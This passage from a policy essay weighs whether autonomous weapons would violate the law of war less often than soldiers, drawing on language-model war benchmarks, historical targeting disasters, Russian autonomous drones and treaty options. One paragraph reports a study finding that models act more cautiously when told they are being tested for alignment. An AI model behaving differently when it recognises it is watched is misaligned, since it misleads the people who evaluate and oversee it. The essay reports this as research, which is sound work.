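Each hostage can prefer the careful squad because it is safer for her. Sparrow would say that this is just the consequentialist reason, that fewer people would die, but the two reasons aren't quite the same. In Lenman's example, policy F saves more lives than policy E, but nobody in the unlucky million would have reason to choose F.

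Williams's evidence compares remotely piloted drones with the Pakistani army, so it doesn't show what those civilians would think of a drone that chose its own targets. Even if most of them approved, they could not give up the rights of neighbours who didn't approve.

### Better than which soldier

Arkin's standard does not specify which soldiers a machine has to beat. An army could compare the machine with its average soldier, but that standard is too low if the army could easily train its troops better. The *Blog of the APA* essay uses the average performance of weapons under human control, such as remotely piloted drones. It requires a machine only to match that average, because its argument is about sparing soldiers guilt and trauma. Matching that average may still be a higher standard than Arkin's, since a drone pilot is in no danger and often has more time than a soldier on patrol.

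The hardest standard for an autonomous weapon to meet may be a soldier assisted by AI, since better sensors and faster analysis can help soldiers without making the weapon autonomous. In another invented example, average soldiers wrongly attack 5 of every 100 targets, well-trained soldiers 3, and well-trained soldiers with good software 1. A robot that wrongly attacks 2 is better than the first two groups and worse than the third.

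Software might also make soldiers worse if they defer to it too readily, and Wood and colleagues report concerns that it could increase harm to civilians. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* observes that engineers often cannot tell whether a person or a machine should control a task, so an army would need to try each combination.

The most useful comparison is between an autonomous weapon and the best alternative a commander actually has. Horowitz similarly recommends comparing autonomous weapons with existing ones in realistic scenarios. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, the commander cannot use a remote pilot but can usually call off the attack.

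*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects direct comparisons between machines and soldiers, because a weapon's reliability depends on where people use it and how well they understand it. A rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory may often jam in a sandy desert unless its owner cleans it regularly. The article proposes comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use ordinary ones. This is sensible, because even an autonomous weapon needs technicians to maintain it and a commander to decide where it goes. Under this approach, an army may learn little about how its own conscripts would perform from the good results of another army's experts.

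The comparison also depends on what counts as a mistake. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2020) retells a story from Paul Scharre's time in a sniper team in Afghanistan. A little girl herding goats circled the team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. Scharre treats her as a combatant whom a machine might lawfully have attacked, but he and his comrades did not shoot her. Arkin's standard counts only violations of the law of war, so it would not penalize a machine for killing her or credit the soldiers for sparing her. A machine could therefore do better than soldiers by that standard and still kill people whom soldiers would rightly spare.

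Shared faults and enemy tricks can also make averages misleading. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill about 30 people every year. Drones wrongly kill 5 a year for nine years, then 200 in the tenth, when an enemy discovers how to fool them. Over the decade, the drones average (9 × 5 + 200) / 10 = 24.5 deaths a year, which is about 18% fewer than soldiers. But anyone who studied them in one of the first nine years would have thought they killed about 83% fewer.

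### Who sets the standard

Armies have no shared standard for comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that without one, governments can easily evade oversight. It proposes a voluntary international consortium to write standards for testing the weapons under realistic conditions and update those standards as new failures are found.

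*Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* suggests that many designs, especially those that use machine learning, will probably fail demanding tests, and that arms companies and interested armies may then push for easier ones. Arkin's standard is particularly vulnerable to this pressure because an army can make its robots look good by comparing them with bad soldiers. A voluntary consortium could do little to stop a government that wanted to make that comparison.

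If a standard allows some mistakes, someone has to count them. In Simpson and Müller's example, a malaria drug may cause hallucinations in no more than 1 in 1,000 patients, and one patient's hallucinations cannot show whether it exceeds that limit. One wrongful death likewise cannot show whether a weapon is within its tolerance level, so an army has to investigate its strikes to find out.

### Fewer mistakes but more deaths

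A weapon that causes fewer wrongful deaths per strike can still cause more in total if it is used more often. In a hypothetical campaign, piloted aircraft carry out 1,000 strikes and cause 3 wrongful deaths per 100 strikes, or 30 in total. Autonomous drones cause only 1 per 100, but because they are cheap and need no pilots, the army carries out 5,000 strikes with them, causing 50 wrongful deaths.

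- Piloted aircraft: 0.03 × 1,000 = 30 wrongful deaths
- Autonomous drones: 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 wrongful deaths

The number of wrongful deaths rises by two-thirds even though the error rate falls by two-thirds. The drones would save lives only if the army used them for fewer than 3,000 strikes.

The result also depends on what the extra strikes replace. Suppose the army would otherwise have shelled those 4,000 targets, causing 2 wrongful deaths per 100 attacks. Without the drones, 30 + 80 = 110 people would have died wrongly, so the drones save 60 lives. But if the army would otherwise have left those targets alone, the extra strikes add 40 deaths. Those strikes might still save lives by shortening the war, but the army would need evidence of this.

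Autonomous weapons would probably lead to more strikes. Sparrow notes that remotely piloted aircraft send so much data by satellite that an army can fly only a limited number at once. They also need trained operators. Autonomy eases both limits, and Arkin lists "force multiplication" among the benefits the military expects.

A weapon that halved the wrongful deaths in each war would not reduce the total if governments fought twice as many similar wars. Sparrow thinks robotic weapons will make war more likely because leaders will not have to worry about their own soldiers being killed. He also expects armies to use these weapons more aggressively in peacetime. Simpson and Müller, who defend autonomous weapons, call this a serious objection and do not try to settle it.

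The *Blog of the APA* essay replies that the objection applies equally to remotely piloted drones and to any other technology that makes fighting safer. It adds that the degree to which safer wars tempt governments to fight is a question of fact, and that critics have not shown that autonomous weapons increase this temptation more than earlier technology did. Sparrow agrees that the problem is not unique to autonomous weapons.

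But an objection can be good even if it applies to several weapons. How much autonomy adds to the problem probably depends on the country. A country that already fights by remote control puts few of its soldiers at risk, so autonomy would mainly let it attack more often. Autonomy might lead a country that would otherwise have to send infantry to start a war it would have avoided.

Making war easier can sometimes be good, because a government might stop a massacre abroad if it could do so without losing soldiers. Paul Kahn, whom Sparrow cites, objected that rescuers who avoid all risk themselves, and so leave the people they came to save in more danger, seem to value their own lives above those people's. This objection is weaker if autonomous weapons make both the rescuers and the people they rescue safer, but the weapons would also make it easier for a government to start an unjust war.

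## What tests, war and past forecasts show

An army needs to know how often people and machines attack unlawfully in similar situations, whichever soldiers it uses as its benchmark. Hardly anyone has published such figures. The evidence comes from written tests, investigations of a few disasters and scattered reports from the front, and most of it covers only people or only machines.

### Language models in written battles

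*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of how well AI follows the law of war. It gives language models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. In each, the model plays a tactical commander and drafts its own plan. Three experts in military law turned the legal principles into checklists. Three language models then marked every plan against the checklists, and the majority decided whether it was lawful. A model's compliance score is its number of lawful decisions divided by the number of times the law restricted what the commander could do.

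The researchers tested nine models in January and February 2026. The last three in the table are small enough to run on a laptop.

| Model | Compliance with the law of war | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
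| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27%, indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%, restricted weapons 11% and other kinds 5%. The best models mostly made subtle mistakes about proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them. Critics of autonomous weapons would expect proportionality to be the hardest part. But reasonable commanders disagree about what is excessive, so some of the proportionality violations may reflect the same kind of disagreement between the model and the experts who wrote the checklist.

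The top scores are also less precise than they look. The three models that did the marking were among the nine tested. When the researchers compared them with human experts on 27 scenarios, each marker disagreed with the experts in 7% to 15% of cases. A majority vote of the three is probably more accurate than any one marker, but Claude's violation rate was only 8%, so marking errors could account for much of that rate or hide other violations.

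Models that reasoned before answering complied more often, by 3.8 percentage points on average. Li and colleagues also scored each plan's tactical quality from 0 to 1, and Claude averaged 0.84. Its score fell to 0.74 when they removed 40% of the information, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% with conflicting reports. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other, when they should have become more cautious. This resembles the "scenario fulfilment" that Arkin hoped machines would avoid.

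The results for small models matter because armies want autonomy partly for drones that have lost their radio link, and those drones have to carry their own model because they can't reach one in a data centre. To fit models onto cheap hardware, engineers often compress them by storing their numbers less precisely. The strongest compression in the test cut Llama-3.2-3B's compliance from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the model still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. Small models are improving quickly, but in early 2026 those that could fit on a drone were far worse than larger models.

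Answering questions about the law of war is easier than applying it. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested mostly older models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics, and average scores ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%. In one question, an attack offers a significant military advantage but will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that it may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive. WARBENCH did not specify which rule applied, and most violations happened because a model failed to recognise that a rule applied.

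Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied how models act when they aren't asked about the law. In each of 90 simulated crises, one model played all six governments over 14 turns. Each government could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on military targets, dual-use targets such as power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

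| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per simulation | Dual-use targets struck per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Dual-use strikes can be lawful, but an army that deliberately bombs a refugee camp commits a war crime. Six governments taking three actions on each of 14 turns could take 252 actions in a simulation, so Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation were about 1.4% of the possible actions. The average number of civilian deaths that Drinkall assigned to each dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall admits that a list on which half the actions were attacks may have encouraged aggression.

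All these scores are already old, because developers have since replaced the models in Drinkall's study several times and released stronger ones than those in WARBENCH. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) used newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but studied decisions to start a war. The 20 models rated their willingness to attack from 0 to 100. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling them they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Choosing targets is a different task, but the result is a reason to doubt that a model will be as careful in combat as it is when it recognises that it is being tested.

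None of these four studies compares the models with soldiers who answered the same questions, so nobody can say whether a trained officer would do better or worse than 92%. Drinkall recommends such a comparison as future work. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human experts in 2024 and found that the two behaved differently, but in wargames about an international crisis.

American tests have directly compared people and software on the simpler task of recognising objects. Analysts working with the army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software was right about 60% of the time. Those figures became public in 2024, and image recognition has improved since then.

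### Four mistakes by people and machines

Investigators have reconstructed some wartime mistakes in enough detail to separate what people got wrong from what their equipment got wrong.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal. Sailors nevertheless reported a fighter descending towards them, and the captain had it shot down, killing all 290 people on board. The mistake was mainly human, but the equipment made it more likely. The main displays did not directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and the system had given the airliner a new tracking number and assigned the old one to another aircraft.

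During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly did not work. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both crew members. In April, the system showed a missile that did not exist, and a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. Both errors began in the equipment, and people failed to correct them. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the system for being largely automatic and the army for training its operators to trust the software.

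In October 2015, an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The aircraft had lost some of its communications, and after it moved away to avoid a suspected missile, its targeting system misdirected the crew to an open field. They searched for a building that matched the description they had been given and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft moved back, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with their first choice. They had taken off without the list of protected sites, and a headquarters that had the hospital's coordinates did not stop them in time.

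In Kabul in August 2021, a drone crew and their commanders followed a white car for about eight hours and concluded that the driver was carrying explosives for an attack on the airport. He was an aid worker, and the containers they had seen him load held water. The missile hit the car as intended and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what fits an existing belief.

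The Vincennes case best supports Arkin's argument, because a machine acting on the ship's own data might have spared the airliner. The Kabul strike is harder for him to explain. The drone crew were in no danger and had hours to watch, so they were free of two of the pressures he expects machines to avoid. They may still have been anxious, since a bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport three days earlier. But a machine would have had to identify the containers' contents from the same video. The Patriot failures weaken both sides' arguments, because the software made the mistake and keeping a person in charge did not prevent the deaths.

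Four cases cannot show how often people or machines make mistakes. Investigators study disasters, not the many times when a sailor or a computer correctly held fire.

### Software that recommends targets

A fifth disaster involved newer software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

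The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By about 2017, it had its own entrances and was walled off from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a program that was not connected to the database the military uses to choose targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that others reviewed the building several more times without correcting the database.

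The site then went into Maven labeled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, along with other potential targets. The software, made by the company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data and cut some planning work from hours to minutes. The school was among the targets recommended for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

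The Pentagon had also cut many of its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, leaving one person doing this work at the command that ran the attack. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

Maven is not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the target and launched the missiles. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* adds that the available reporting does not show that AI decided to attack a school. The case is still relevant to autonomous weapons, because one that relied on the same database entry would have hit the same building, however reliably it followed its instructions. A weapon that examined the site itself might have detected the playground. Since the attack, Palantir has added a function that searches the intelligence behind each target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work says it has already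 found some. Better software might therefore have prevented the deaths, as might a staff member with the time and authority to check the target.

### Weapons that chose their own targets

In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied to the Libyan government had used drones, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating fighters the year before. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. People often cite Libya as the place where an autonomous weapon first attacked human beings, but the panel did not establish that any of the weapons had selected a target alone in that battle, or killed anyone while doing so. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each attack.

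There is much more evidence from Ukraine, but most of it concerns drones that are only semi-autonomous. Usually an operator chooses a target, and software guides the drone over the last few hundred metres in case jamming cuts the radio link. McAuliffe reports in *Lethal algorithms* that a Ukrainian drone hit a Russian tank this way in November 2025.

In early 2025, Russia introduced a drone called the V2U, which can choose a target after launch. Some of the V2Us that Ukrainians recovered later that year had no equipment for communicating with an operator.

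The best-documented attack took place on 6 July 2026 in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation of it. Russian operators launched about six small drones towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, without giving them a specific target. The software in one drone selected a target, most likely the propane tanks. The drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three, including a 19-year-old student.

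Investigators had strong evidence that nobody was flying the drones. They found cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. Two of the drones contained a small Nvidia computer that sells for as little as $249, and its unencrypted code listed the targets the drones had been trained to attack. Nvidia does not sell the computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

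McAuliffe describes the drone as only partly autonomous, because people chose the general area. It was an autonomous weapon by the American definition, because no operator selected the object it attacked. People choose the general area for almost every weapon, so almost none of the weapons that critics want to ban would count as fully autonomous by McAuliffe's standard.

The attack shows that autonomous weapons now kill civilians, but it is weak evidence on whether they choose targets worse than people do. The software seems to have picked the kind of object it was trained to find, but the drone missed. A pilot aiming at the same tanks might also have missed. People had already made the most dangerous decision by sending the drone to a petrol station beside an apartment building. Published accounts of the code describe images for navigation and a list of things to attack, but nothing like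 Arkin's ethical governor.

Drones of this kind also differ from the language models in WARBENCH. These drones use computer vision, which engineers train on thousands of pictures to recognise categories such as "military truck" or "person", according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A language model's score on a legal test therefore gives almost no information about the weapons now in use.

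Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister says those tests killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*. There were reports of autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, but McAuliffe doubts that they chose their own targets, because people may have programmed the targets in advance.

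### Why armies publish so few error rates

Armies have a good reason to keep some of their weapons' error rates secret. An enemy who learned that a drone often mistakes farm machinery for tanks in fog could park tractors beside its tanks as decoys in foggy weather.

Often, though, nobody knows the figure. After a strike in enemy territory, the attacker may never learn who died, and a drone without a radio link can't send back video of its last seconds. The public's knowledge of Zaporizhzhia comes from Ukrainians who examined the wreckage, but an army can't examine the wreckage of its own drones when they land behind enemy lines.

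Governments may also find the truth embarrassing. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab investigation had been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon had still not released it. President Trump had said in July that perhaps nobody would ever be able to say what happened.

The figures that armies publish are often hard to use. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January. Without the number of failed strikes, the increase doesn't show that the guidance became more accurate, because the army may just have launched more drones. A strike that hits its target also counts as a success even if the target was wrongly chosen.

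One of the few public error rates came from a leak about Lavender, a program that recommended people to attack but did not control a weapon. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers had used Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The magazine's sources said that a check of a sample had found the program right about 90% of the time, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each name. If the 90% rate held for the whole list, Lavender marked about 3,700 people wrongly. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to check every target independently.

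Figures for soldiers are just as scarce, and even the survey of American troops in Iraq did not cover killings. So an army that tested its drones honestly would struggle to tell how much better or worse they were than its infantry.

### Driverless cars as a comparison

Driving is one of the few dangerous tasks for which there are good figures on both people and machines. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026. It found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. The company has an interest in the result, but crashes leave damaged cars, injured people and insurance claims, which would be hard to hide.

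In the same month, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch of road closed for construction and one tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. Few human drivers would have driven into the closed stretch, but several of the cars did because they share the same software. A machine can therefore be much safer than people on average and still fail in situations that people handle easily.

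This is encouraging for Arkin, since many people once doubted that a computer could drive through a city. It also shows the kind of evidence that would support his claim. Waymo could compare hundreds of millions of miles driven by its cars with human driving on similar roads.

An army would need a lot of evidence too. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a drone attacks the wrong people in fewer than 1 in 100 strikes. If each strike is independent, the drone would need about 300 strikes in a row without such a mistake, because a drone with an error rate of exactly 1% would manage that only about 5% of the time:

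0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The army would need about 3,000 strikes to be equally confident of a rate below 1 in 1,000. It would have to investigate every strike, and start again if a software update or a new enemy tactic changed how the drone behaved.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A car should avoid hitting anyone, so it doesn't have to distinguish soldiers from civilians. A car can usually stop when it can't interpret a scene. A drone can likewise hold its fire, but an army won't want one that does so too often. Waymo can also keep its cars off roads they handle badly. A commander can sometimes restrict weapons in the same way, but an enemy has an incentive to move the fighting to places where the weapons perform badly.

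The biggest difference between driving and war is that an enemy tries to make the machine fail. Other drivers make mistakes, but they rarely try to cause a crash. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. If protesters with no budget could do that, an army with engineers and captured drones could find more harmful tricks, such as making an ambulance look like a missile launcher. Waymo's record comes from roads where hardly anyone was trying to make its cars fail, so it can't show how often machines would fail against an enemy.

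### How past forecasts have turned out

Around 2013 Arkin expected machines to outperform soldiers eventually in narrow missions, but not soon. He was right that it would take time, since thirteen years later no army has published evidence that its autonomous weapons obey the law of war better than its soldiers do. In 2017 he estimated that the necessary ethical software was ten or twenty years away, between 2027 and 2037, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. But he did not foresee that a country would field weapons that choose their own targets before anyone had shown that software could keep them within the law, as Russia did with its drones.

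In 2016, Horowitz thought that no military was planning to build a drone that hunted for targets and fired by itself, a view that was out of date within a decade. Sharkey's fifty-year guess about visual discrimination has proved even less accurate.

Sparrow's forecast that machines would need human-level AI to judge context and proportionality well is harder to score because it was conditional. The WARBENCH results count somewhat against it, since models that still fell short of people in many ways made lawful plans in most of the scenarios. But the scenarios gave the facts in writing, and a drone would have to detect them. The sharp drop when reports conflicted suggests that the models were worst at the part of the task that most worried Sparrow.

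If Sparrow was right about the condition, it may soon be met. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate predictions, did worst. AI experts were closer but still too cautious, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

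Forecasts about machines in the physical world have sometimes been too optimistic. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but the company missed that date. Waymo's cars now work well, but they took years longer than many engineers had expected. The delay came partly from rare situations, such as unusual roadworks, which also caused problems for Waymo in California.

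Todd's findings give good reason to distrust anyone who says machines will not manage a task for the foreseeable future. They make the performance claim seem more likely to come true, because an autonomous weapon needs many of the abilities that have improved quickly, including recognising objects and reasoning about unfamiliar situations. But models get clear feedback on their mistakes in mathematics and programming, because mathematicians can check a proof and a computer can check whether a program runs. They would rarely get such feedback on strikes. Todd's findings also do little to resolve the doubts about missing information and a deceptive enemy.

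## How to act while the answer is unknown

The evidence does not yet show whether autonomous weapons will violate the law of war less often than soldiers do, but governments have to choose a policy anyway. Russia has already launched drones that pick their own targets. If a government waits for proof, the armies that deploy such weapons first will make the choice for it.

### Four policies

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty now. Its best argument is that a treaty will probably be harder to agree in ten years than it is today, because armies rarely want to give up a weapon they have bought, trained with and planned battles around. In a joint statement that Human Rights Watch published before the Geneva conference, Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International urged governments to act "before these systems become entrenched in military practice".

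The three organisations wanted governments to spend a year negotiating a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, rather than ban them all. Someone can support this without believing that machines will always perform badly. They may think that nobody has proved machines will perform well, or that delegating the decision to kill is wrong however well machines perform. The burden of proof would fall on any government that wants a prohibited weapon. That burden would be heavy, because the government would have to persuade others to amend the treaty or else leave it.

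Arkin prefers a moratorium, which Heyns recommended to the United Nations in April 2013. Engineers would continue their research, but armies would not field the weapons until they met international standards. Arkin would then have armies introduce them gradually. He doubts that anyone could enforce an outright ban, and mentions that Pope Innocent II banned the crossbow in 1139.

A moratorium makes most sense to someone who thinks the performance claim may well be true and that tests could confirm it. In theory, a moratorium puts the burden of proof on developers. But Arkin found it hard to imagine governments agreeing to one unless someone showed that the weapons clearly violated the law of war. If he is right, opponents would have to prove their case first.

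Governments tried something similar at the Hague conference of 1899, where they put a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. The American delegate William Crozier had argued for the time limit, saying that balloons were too inaccurate to use responsibly but that better ones might one day shorten battles and spare lives. The ban would end on a set date whether or not anyone had shown that bombing from the air would spare civilians. It expired, several great powers did not join its renewal in 1907, and within forty years air forces were burning whole cities.

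The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. Developers would have to prove that a weapon is predictable, but the ban on targeting people would apply whatever they proved. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the organisation, said in NPR's *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026) that the moral problem of letting an algorithm make life-and-death decisions is "not something that you can fix with better technology."

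This policy is attractive because it prohibits the weapons that face the most serious objections and still lets a navy defend its ships at sea, where military targets are easier to tell from civilian ones. But the policy doesn't quite fit the moral argument behind it. A machine that destroys a tank also kills the crew, and if being killed by a machine disrespects a soldier on foot, it seems to disrespect a soldier inside a vehicle too.

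The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a new treaty. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), they argued that weapons become autonomous in small steps, each of which may look sensible, so it is unclear where a ban should start. They also thought a ban would restrain law-abiding governments more than others and might lose a chance to save civilians. They wanted governments to judge each weapon under existing law and develop shared standards as they learned more. Additional Protocol I already requires its members to review new weapons, and the United States does so as a matter of policy.

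Case-by-case review allows for the performance claim to be true of some weapons and false of others, but it assumes that a reviewer can tell which. An army has to satisfy its own lawyers, while outsiders who want to stop a weapon must prove it unlawful, usually without seeing the tests. Because armies publish so few error rates, proving this is nearly impossible until something goes wrong.

These policies would have applied differently to the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia. A moratorium would have prohibited its use, because nobody had shown that its attacks would comply with the law. The Red Cross's rules would have forbidden the attack, because a petrol station is not military by nature. Case-by-case review would have left the decision to Russia's own military lawyers. Existing law already forbids attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective, and Russia launched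 the drones anyway. This is a reason not to rely on existing law alone, but it is no evidence that Russia would have obeyed a new treaty.

### How likely the optimists must be to be right

A made-up example shows how much the choice depends on the odds. Suppose that soldiers would cause 1,000 wrongful deaths in a war. Machines would cause 600 if the optimists are right about them and 1,800 if the optimists are wrong. If p is the probability that the optimists are right, the expected number of wrongful deaths with machines is:

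600p + 1,800(1 − p) = 1,800 − 1,200p

Machines and soldiers have the same expected toll, 1,000 wrongful deaths, when the probability that machines would cause fewer is two-thirds. At even odds, the army should expect 1,200 wrongful deaths from machines and keep its soldiers. The threshold is above one half because machines would cause 800 more wrongful deaths than soldiers if the prediction is wrong, but only 400 fewer if it is right.

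Other considerations can be added to the sum. Let c be any further harm from deploying the machines, and b any further harm from refusing to, both measured in wrongful deaths. The break-even probability becomes:

p = (800 + c − b) / 1,200

| What the army takes into account | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Only the deaths in the original example | 800 / 1,200 = 67% |
| Copies of the machines spread, causing 200 more deaths | 1,000 / 1,200 = 83% |
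| An enemy deploys anyway, and refusing to match it prolongs the war and causes 200 more deaths | 600 / 1,200 = 50% |
| The moral reason against machine killing weighs as much as 100 deaths | 900 / 1,200 = 75% |

Spread matters because a commander can ground the army's own drones but cannot recall a design that other people have captured, copied or bought. Even if the optimists were certain to be right, 400 more deaths caused by copies would leave the machines no better than soldiers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against these weapons, makes this case in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. It estimates that small armed drones could eventually cost $100 each to make. Allowing for delivery and for half of the drones failing, each death would cost $400, so someone with $40 million could kill 100,000 people without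 an army.

An enemy's machines lower the threshold only if deploying one's own would end the war sooner. Answering unreliable machines with more unreliable machines may kill more civilians. But the enemy's decision to deploy can also weaken the argument from spread. If its weapons will reach armed groups anyway, the army's restraint may not prevent those 200 deaths, in which case they no longer count against deployment. Each government can reason this way about the other, so both may deploy machines that neither would have deployed alone. A treaty could change this reasoning, provided each side could check that the other was complying.

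The last row of the table covers someone who thinks an in-principle objection to machine killing counts but can be outweighed. Every 12 deaths' worth of weight they give the objection raises the threshold by one percentage point. No threshold applies to someone who thinks machine killing is absolutely wrong.

So far, the army has had to choose machines or soldiers for the whole war. Suppose it can instead test the machines on ranges while soldiers fight the first tenth of the war, and that the tests will show whether the optimists are right. Soldiers would cause 100 wrongful deaths in that time, and good machines would cause 60. Testing therefore results in 40 more wrongful deaths if the optimists are right, but prevents 800 if they are wrong. If p is the probability that they are right, deploying at once is better only if 40p is greater than 800(1 − p), so p must be above about 95%.

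That figure assumes that an army must keep using bad machines once it has deployed them. If it could recognise the failure after a tenth of the war and send the soldiers back in, the mistake would cause 80 deaths, and the threshold for skipping the tests would fall back to 67%. The case for testing first is therefore strongest for weapons that cannot be withdrawn after deployment.

Real tests would be less reliable, because a test range cannot include every trick an enemy will think of. Suppose good designs always pass and bad ones pass a quarter of the time. If an army expects 4 of 12 designs to be good, it should expect those 4 to pass, along with 2 of the 8 bad ones. A design that passes then has a 4 in 6 chance of being good, so even this imperfect test raises the probability from one-third to the two-thirds the army needs.

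The Future of Life Institute's essay argues that the risk of a larger war outweighs all such gains. Suppose machines would save 50,000 soldiers in a conventional war, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people. Raising the chance of the war turning nuclear by 1 in 20,000 would cancel the benefit. The essay gives a reason to expect an increase: armies want machines that they can predict but their enemies can't. When such machines fight each other, they may escalate the conflict before anyone can stop them, and better AI could make this worse.

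The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can measure a change of 1 in 20,000 in the probability of nuclear war. If autonomous weapons reduced the risk by the same amount, perhaps by ending a war sooner, the same calculation would support using them just as strongly. The calculation is a good reason to keep such weapons away from confrontations between nuclear powers, but it is less useful for deciding whether an army should use them against an insurgent group's vehicles in a desert.

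### Whether a ban is premature

Arkin's objection that a ban is premature has some force. In the invented example, a ban leads to 400 more deaths if the optimists are right. That is a serious loss, and campaigners who don't mention it are considering only one side of the comparison.

But a ban does harm only once the good machines exist, and Arkin did not expect them soon. Until then it does very little harm, as long as it allows research and governments can lift it later. Ignorance is also as good a reason not to deploy the weapons as it is not to ban them. The law of war already has a rule for doubt in a single attack. Under Additional Protocol I, soldiers who are unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar rule for new weapons would put the burden of proof on the army.

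In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army was known to have used them in war. But few generals thought they needed these lasers, which were also much easier to define than autonomous weapons.

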